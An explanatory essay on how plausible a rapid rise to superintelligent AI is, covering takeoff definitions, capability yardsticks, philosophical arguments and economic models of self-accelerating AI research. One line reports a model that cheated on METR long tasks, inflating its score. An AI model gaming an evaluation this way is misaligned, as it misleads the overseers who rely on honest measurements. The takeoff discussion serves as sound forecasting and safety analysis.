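# How plausible is a rapid rise to superintelligent AI?

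## What a rapid rise to superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. A rapid rise would mean that one appears within months or a few years of AI reaching roughly human level. People have asked whether this could happen since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. The transition from roughly human level to superintelligence is called takeoff, and people describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

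A rapid rise to superintelligence was a theoretical question for decades, but it has become a practical one because AI now does part of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and that the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, are among the paper's authors, as are senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

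### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main training run, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and code and repeatedly adjust the weights until it gets good at predicting what comes next. A run can take three months or more.

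Post-training turns this raw predictor into something useful. Developers first give the model examples of good answers. They then set it problems and strengthen whatever led to success, which is called reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can easily check, such as writing a formal proof or a program with tests. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the resulting gains came largely without bigger training runs.

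Running the finished model is called inference. Every word the model produces takes some computation, so the number of chips limits how much work it can do. But the weights are numbers, so a developer can copy them freely and run many copies side by side. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, executes it, reads the result and carries on, which is why it makes sense to talk of AI doing research.

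Researchers test ideas on trial models before they commit to a large run, and these experiments use far more computing power than training the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into training that was not directly used in a public product.

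AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute, meaning computing power, determines how big a model can be, how long it can train and how many experiments researchers can run. Data is what the model learns from, whether people wrote it or the model produced it by attempting problems with checkable answers. Algorithms, the methods of training and running models, determine how much capability a given amount of compute and data produces. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year. Estimates that cover the whole training process put the efficiency gain at a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year.

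AI could also improve some inputs faster than others. Better chips need factories and data centres, which take years to build, but a developer can start using a better algorithm almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on what they call a software-driven explosion, in which the hardware stays roughly the same and all the progress comes from better software.

### Terms that come apart

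Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues found definitions ranging from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers nearly every technology in history, to one that has fully automated the process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines RSI broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reserves "full" RSI for systems that build ever more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. As of August 2026, RSI was under way by OpenAI's definition but had not arrived by Axios' definition, so an announcement that it has begun means little unless we know which definition the speaker has in mind.

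Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter idea, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing hardware do not grow. An intelligence explosion is stronger still, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Handing all AI research over to AI would not by itself guarantee a rapid rise to superintelligence. Suppose a lab has done this and its stock of chips is fixed. Each time the quality of its software doubles, the AI does twice as much research per month. The first doubling takes six months. How long later doublings take depends on how much harder each one is than the one before.

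If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, a workforce that is twice as productive needs one and a half times as long to complete it. After a doubling that took six months, the next would take nine months, then thirteen and a half, then about twenty. The lab's progress would slow even though AI does all of its research.

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times the work of the last. The intervals shrink by a quarter each time, from six months to four and a half to a little under three and a half. This acceleration sustains itself, but it could still stop well short of superintelligence. If the software has room for just three more doublings, the lab's software ends up eight times as good by the lab's own measure, which may be nowhere near enough to outdo the best humans at everything. Some parts of the work do have limits like this. Cunningham and colleagues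 give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in efficiency.

The same lab shows how researchers differ over what counts as an "explosion". In the accelerating case, the intervals add up to less than 24 months no matter how many are counted, so in theory the lab fits infinitely many doublings into two years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for cases like this, where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances squeezed into months or less. Suppose the lab manages ten doublings and then stalls. The last five take a little over four months in total, compared with two and a half years at the original pace. This could be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but not by Cunningham and colleagues'.

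The definition that specifies months is the right one for discussing events in the world. Progress can become infinite in an equation, but Chan and colleagues point out that real constraints rule this out, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware runs only so fast. They concede that nobody has yet turned their own definition into a precise test. They also note that a software-driven explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration. But such acceleration can occur without an explosion. If each doubling took one per cent less time than the last, progress would be accelerating by itself, but nobody would notice for years.

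### When, how fast and how far

People debating superintelligence often conflate three questions: when AI will reach human level, how fast it will then improve beyond that level, and how far it will improve before levelling off. The answer to the first doesn't settle the second. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2028 but slow progress afterward, perhaps because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. It is also consistent to think that human-level AI is decades away and that the rest of the rise will then take only a few months.

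Different evidence bears on when AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve, and how far it can go. Predictions of timing mostly extend past trends. Speed depends on how strongly improvements in AI accelerate further AI research, and how far AI can go depends on the limits to improvement. Timing and speed are still linked, because if AI speeds up research before it reaches human level, it will reach that level sooner.

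"Human level" has no sharp boundary. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi describes OpenAI's November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. An AI can be far above human level at one kind of work while well below it at another, so takeoff may have no clear starting date.

AI could improve rapidly without reaching superintelligence as defined above. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities used to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones doing so. Even a rise across all capabilities would take time to reach most people because, as Axios observes, companies would still have to redesign how they work and governments would have to develop expertise.

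### What the two main yardsticks measure

Any claim about speed needs a scale to measure it on, and two come up constantly.

One measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times paid, skilled professionals on most of them. It runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

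The two hours refer to how long a human expert would need for the task. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. GPT-5's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real jobs. The human testers know as little about the project as a new hire would, so someone who already knew it would be faster. The number also applies only to software and similar work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and that one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

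METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with version 1.1 of its task set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that this later OpenAI model had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Longer tasks help, but they don't resolve a problem raised in the January note. Nobody has settled whether a three-year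 time horizon would mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or doing it entirely alone.

The other yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is broader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into a single number. It estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of them, and models score higher by doing well on the hard ones. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even when the tests that suited the older model are too easy for the newer one. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

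The ECI has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent at its speciality. The index also leaves out any ability that the benchmarks don't test.

Both measures have a subtler problem that matters more for the question of speed. We can only tell that progress has sped up if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI intends the ECI to work like this, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. There is direct evidence that the time horizon's steps are uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found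 that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossing the easy stretch would seem to leap ahead even if research were moving at the same pace as before.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are level on the ECI, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez illustrates the past year's progress with a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years before AI helped to settle it. Inside OpenAI, agents complete an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the company says humans are still central to the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic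 in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Doubling the pace means roughly two years of progress in one year, which is much slower than years of progress in months.

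## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

Doubling the pace of research matters far more if it leads to further doublings. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, but the classic argument for why comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than any person could. Its successor would be better still at design, and so on. Good wrongly expected the first such machine by 2000, though his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry was a good one.

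### Three premises

The version that philosophers argue about comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
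4. So there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, though he thinks "years" would be reasonable for those as well. So someone could accept the whole argument and still expect takeoff to last decades.

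Chalmers gives two reasons to believe premise 1. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a weakness in the second reason. Intelligence may almost never evolve, and we would still find ourselves on one of the rare planets where it did, because only those planets have observers. In a reply to his critics two years later, Chalmers agreed that this worry was serious enough to make simulation the main argument.

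He also wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, and the serious disputes are about the argument's later premises.

Premise 2 depends on whether the method that gets AI to human level can be improved to go beyond it. Some methods can't. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses, and a perfect simulation of a brain would be no smarter than the brain. Machine learning seems different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects premise 2 has to think that progress stops at roughly the human level, which would be quite a coincidence.

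A more practical objection is that AI doesn't yet do all of the designing. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI judges its own results too poorly to keep the loop going by itself. His comments describe the models of mid-2026 and may not apply to later ones. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, told Schlak he saw about a 10% chance of it within two years and a 50% chance within five.

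### The step that carries the weight

Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough to reach it. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow.

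The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains like these would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every gain to be at least a fixed size. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether AIs could keep making gains of that size.

Chalmers offers little evidence that they could. He points out that Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad (2024) gives two good replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case can't show that returns stay high. And many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

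Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids the second problem because it doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only one ability, perhaps programming, that can be used to build systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and the abilities people care about, such as doing science. The link can be indirect. For example, an AI that was only an excellent programmer might build another system that was an excellent scientist.

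Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that progress in coding doesn't show that models are gaining everything else they would need to improve themselves, because developers have trained them specifically on verifiable tasks. Chalmers called it an open question how strongly gains in one ability are linked to gains in others, though he suspected the links would be strong enough.

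He thought the likeliest obstacle was a different one altogether. People might decide not to build the next system, or the AIs might.

### One runaway project or a whole economy

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of returns on investment. He asks how much extra thinking an AI gains, and how soon, when it uses some of its thinking to improve how it thinks.

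He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

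Yudkowsky expects AI to get high returns on reinvestment with short delays, because it could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. People have used the gains from farming and science to make better tools, but they have not been able to use them to redesign their own brains.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understands it, any single AI is tiny compared with the world economy and will get most of its improvements from elsewhere, so AIs will advance together. Countries advance together in the same way. Poorer countries catch up by importing ideas, so the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, even though knowledge builds on knowledge.

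Yudkowsky replies that species don't work this way. Early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't acquire humans' genetic improvements. AI projects could resemble species if they keep their methods secret, or if their systems are too different for one project's improvements to work in another's. He thinks that if returns are high enough, even a seven-day lead could become unbridgeable. So far AI projects have looked more like countries. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are level on the ECI, which is hard to reconcile with one project pulling far ahead of the rest, although a much faster feedback loop could still produce such a lead.

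Hanson also expected rapid change. He saw four great accelerations in the past, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from these, he suggested that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project could capture the gains than about whether change could be rapid.

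Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to reason from past cases and from quantities that had already been measured. Yudkowsky thought that trends produced by human brains couldn't be trusted to continue once something else did the thinking. He also noted that everyone who reasons from past cases seems to choose different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose computer chips, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. I think both of Yudkowsky's objections are fair.

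 Nobody in 2013 had measured the returns that Yudkowsky was writing about, and nobody had a principled way to choose the right precedent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely good at it, and companies will use it. The pace of change would therefore increase well before superintelligence arrived. He made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even the four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano expected change to be continuous but still very fast.

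Fermi's reactor shows why gradual progress in AI may still lead to an abrupt change. His team pulled out a control rod a few inches at a time, and *k*, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, rose smoothly. Once *k* passed 1, the reaction kept growing instead of levelling off. But Fermi knew when this would happen because he had taken measurements throughout, and gradual progress in AI would give people the same opportunity.

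Anthropic's doubled pace fits Christiano's view, since it is a partial speed-up with humans still involved. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AIs either to stall or to grow explosively in ability, with few in between. But he was describing AIs that improve themselves without outside help, and no AI does that yet.

### Bostrom's ratio and Thorstad's objections

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the disagreement into a simple formula:

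Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the designing, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which could still be quite slow. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Progress then becomes four times as fast each time intelligence doubles, and in his example intelligence approaches infinity as time nears 18 months.

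To justify this assumption, Bostrom suggests that computer systems had been doubling in capacity about every 18 months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that the effort was far from constant. He cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry put vastly more research into them. Productivity in drug research fell even further, from more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI researchers would still face the harder problems that remain.

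Bloom's finding refutes Bostrom's assumption, but it weakens his conclusion less than Thorstad suggests. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, so the eighteenfold increase in effort was spread over roughly 21 doublings, and each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If AIs running on those chips had done the research, and twice the computing capacity had meant twice the research, the supply of research would have doubled at each step while the amount needed rose by 15%. Each doubling would then have come sooner than the last. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, provided they don't get harder too quickly.

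This calculation leaves out the factories, and AI software may behave more like drugs than chips. But it shows that the objection that ideas get harder to find can't settle the matter without an estimate of how much harder they get. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models include this effect and can still produce explosive growth, because making AI more efficient is like hiring more researchers. He adds that these models describe a growing workforce rather than a more intelligent one, so they may understate what could happen.

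Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months. Thorstad warns of physical limits too, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky would reply that brains are far from such limits. Their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, which suggests plenty of room above the human level.

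Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. With the main measures of AI too, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that his own argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

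Thorstad's most general point is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This seems right for the claim he is attacking, that growth will stay explosive until AI is as far above us as we are above mice. Far exceeding the best humans is a lower bar, and AI might reach it without such a long period of explosive growth.

### What history can and cannot show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses around a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had made brains more efficient but extra thinking had brought little benefit, natural selection should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept being useful. The fossil record also gives no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

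Luck is a less convincing explanation for the evolution of early hominids into modern humans than for the evolution of intelligence as a whole. If evolution had to take several steps so difficult that it usually failed, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of any planet where it succeeded. The few million years between early hominids and modern humans are too short for such a step.

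This is decent evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs an enormous increase in hardware, but much weaker evidence about what happens above the human level, for which there is no fossil record. Natural selection also improved brains from the outside, whereas Good's argument is about minds that improve their successors.

Culture further complicates the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans reached the Moon, but no one could have done it alone. Language allowed people to pool knowledge across continents and centuries. If most of the human advantage came from crossing the threshold to language, it may have been a one-time gain that a cleverer AI couldn't repeat. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed that threshold, since they can't copy skills directly between brains as AIs could. He admits that the question is hard to settle from historical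 growth records.

Economic history has a clearer example of feedback. Ord reports that Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the past million years. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, which then supports more people. AI could restart this loop and make it run much faster, because copying an AI researcher is far quicker than raising a human one.

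But the old feedback loop broke down. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites this model to warn against extrapolating from explosive growth, and points to a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord responds that nobody working on these models needs the curve to go on forever, because it might fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of capabilities before it flattens. Kremer's work makes explosive feedback believable, but it can't show how far AI would get before its own feedback loop broke down.

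Individual technologies rarely make sudden jumps, because many people are working on them and each new version builds on the last. The atomic bomb is the standard exception, releasing thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives. The rarity of such jumps is a good reason to doubt that one invention will take AI from human level to superintelligence overnight, but a much weaker reason to doubt a rise over a year or two, which could happen entirely through small steps that come faster and faster.

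The argument depends on how much more research each doubling in the quality of AI software takes than the one before. Researchers can't get this number from any of these precedents, but they can try to estimate it from the record of AI progress. They can also test how much of the research AI can do.

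## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how researchers turn effort into new ideas, and most attempts to calculate whether AI could speed itself up have borrowed it. Chan and colleagues write it like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast *A* is rising. *E* is the amount of research labour by people or AIs.

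The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more research it takes to improve already good software by another ten per cent.

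### Why the threshold is 1

Acceleration means a rising growth rate, so the quantity to watch is the percentage by which *A* grows each month. Dividing the equation by *A* gives:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If a lab adds no researchers, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, and growth slows. With β at 0.5, every doubling of quality cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was. Labs have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring people and buying chips.

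Full automation changes what happens to *E*. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a better algorithm halves the compute that each of them needs. The lab can now run twice as many. Research labour therefore rises in proportion to software quality, and putting that into the formula gives:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is bigger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. The condition for acceleration is then that r is above 1.

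r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input quadruples both software quality and the AI workforce, which is more than enough to double the input again. If r is 0.5, doubling the input raises quality and the workforce by only 41%, and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

If λ is 1, the imaginary lab that needed three times as much work for each doubling has an r of 0.63, and the one that needed one and a half times as much has an r of 1.7. Bloom's figures for computer chips, where research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, give an r of about 5. But Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom counted spending on equipment as well as people, and r is lower if only labour increases.

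Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which assumes that AI already does all the research. The assumption matters because Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work among the evidence that AI software progress needs extra researchers to accelerate, since the help each discovery gives the next isn't enough on its own.

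The weakest step in the derivation is the one from better software to more researchers. It works well for inference efficiency, because halving the compute needed to run an AI lets a lab run twice as many. But existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, the compute needed to make a model. A lab that gets better at training gets smarter AIs instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the increase in intelligence is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

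### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which are consistent with either strong acceleration or an acceleration that quickly dies out.

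They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field each year. For software quality, they had only one average growth rate per field rather than yearly data, so they assumed steady progress. They then used Bayesian inference, starting with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and working out which values best fitted the paper counts and the growth rate.

Counts of language research papers miss a lot of relevant work. For example, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, but papers on vision aren't counted. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025.

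When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. They estimate that software improves about threefold a year. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and compute gets two-thirds of the weight because it took roughly two-thirds of the research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96 for language models, compared with about 1.9 when research input is measured by the number of papers.

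The true figure is probably lower than the paper counts suggest. AI companies' compute grew enormously during the years the estimates cover, and some algorithms, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in big training runs. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from more compute, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part.

Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. The OpenAI measure also leaves out universities, whose ideas the company uses and whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including universities would lower the growth in research input for the same progress, which would raise r. Ord points out that these models count researchers without allowing for greater intelligence, which also suggests a higher r.

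The largest correction would be for compute. If experiments need so much of it that extra AI labour achieves little alone, a simple adjustment by Ho and Whitfill divides all their estimates by three, which puts them below 1. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute from two versions of their model.

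### How quickly the pace would rise

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

The calculation starts with an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

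How long this takes also depends on the difference between λ and β, which determines how strongly progress accelerates. Their ratio, r, determines only whether it accelerates. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.4, but the difference is only 0.2. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 31 months. The table applies the same method to several pairs of exponents, each with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

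| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 72% | 15 months |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 89% | 36 months |

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but the usual assumption is that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) rules out values above 1 for this reason.

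Ho and Whitfill also call such values unrealistic. They hope r can be roughly right even though there is too little data to determine λ and β separately. A roughly correct r would be enough to show whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on the separate values. If r is 1.39 and λ is at most 1, the wait is at least 23 months.

Six extra months matter less than the uncertainty about r. With λ at 1, progress would become ten times as fast in about three years under the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, and in about 15 months under the highest. If r is 0.96, as estimated from OpenAI's staff and chips, progress would never become ten times as fast, because it would slow down slightly with each doubling.

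Discoveries also come at irregular times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces the smooth progress in Chan and colleagues' equation with separate improvements at random times, because the smooth version gives a date without showing how uncertain it is. It also can't show how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. In the 31-month case, the first four doublings take 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 and 3.0 months. A few lucky or unlucky months could easily hide this trend for the first year.

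### A workforce of millions

These timings start from today's rate of progress. But a lab that had just automated its research would have far more researchers than any lab has today, and the timings leave out this effect, which could be the largest.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a lab could run at once. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, and that the lab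 would use all of its capacity for research.

The workforce would also keep growing without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates the workforce would grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price, though, comes from better hardware.

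Applying the equation directly to such a workforce gives implausible results. Going from thousands of researchers to millions is about a thousandfold increase, and even with λ at 0.7, the equation predicts that progress would become 126 times as fast overnight. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion should include a limit on how well a lab can divide up research and combine the results.

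So the jump in the number of researchers could make full automation more dramatic than the 17-month example. Nobody yet knows by how much, because economists developed the equation for economies in which that number grows by a few per cent a year.

### While people still do part of the work

Because AI doesn't yet do all the research, r can't be used to tell whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that can be used for this. In their loop, research makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which adds to the research effort. They estimate the percentage increase at each step from a 1% increase at the step before, then multiply the three estimates. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

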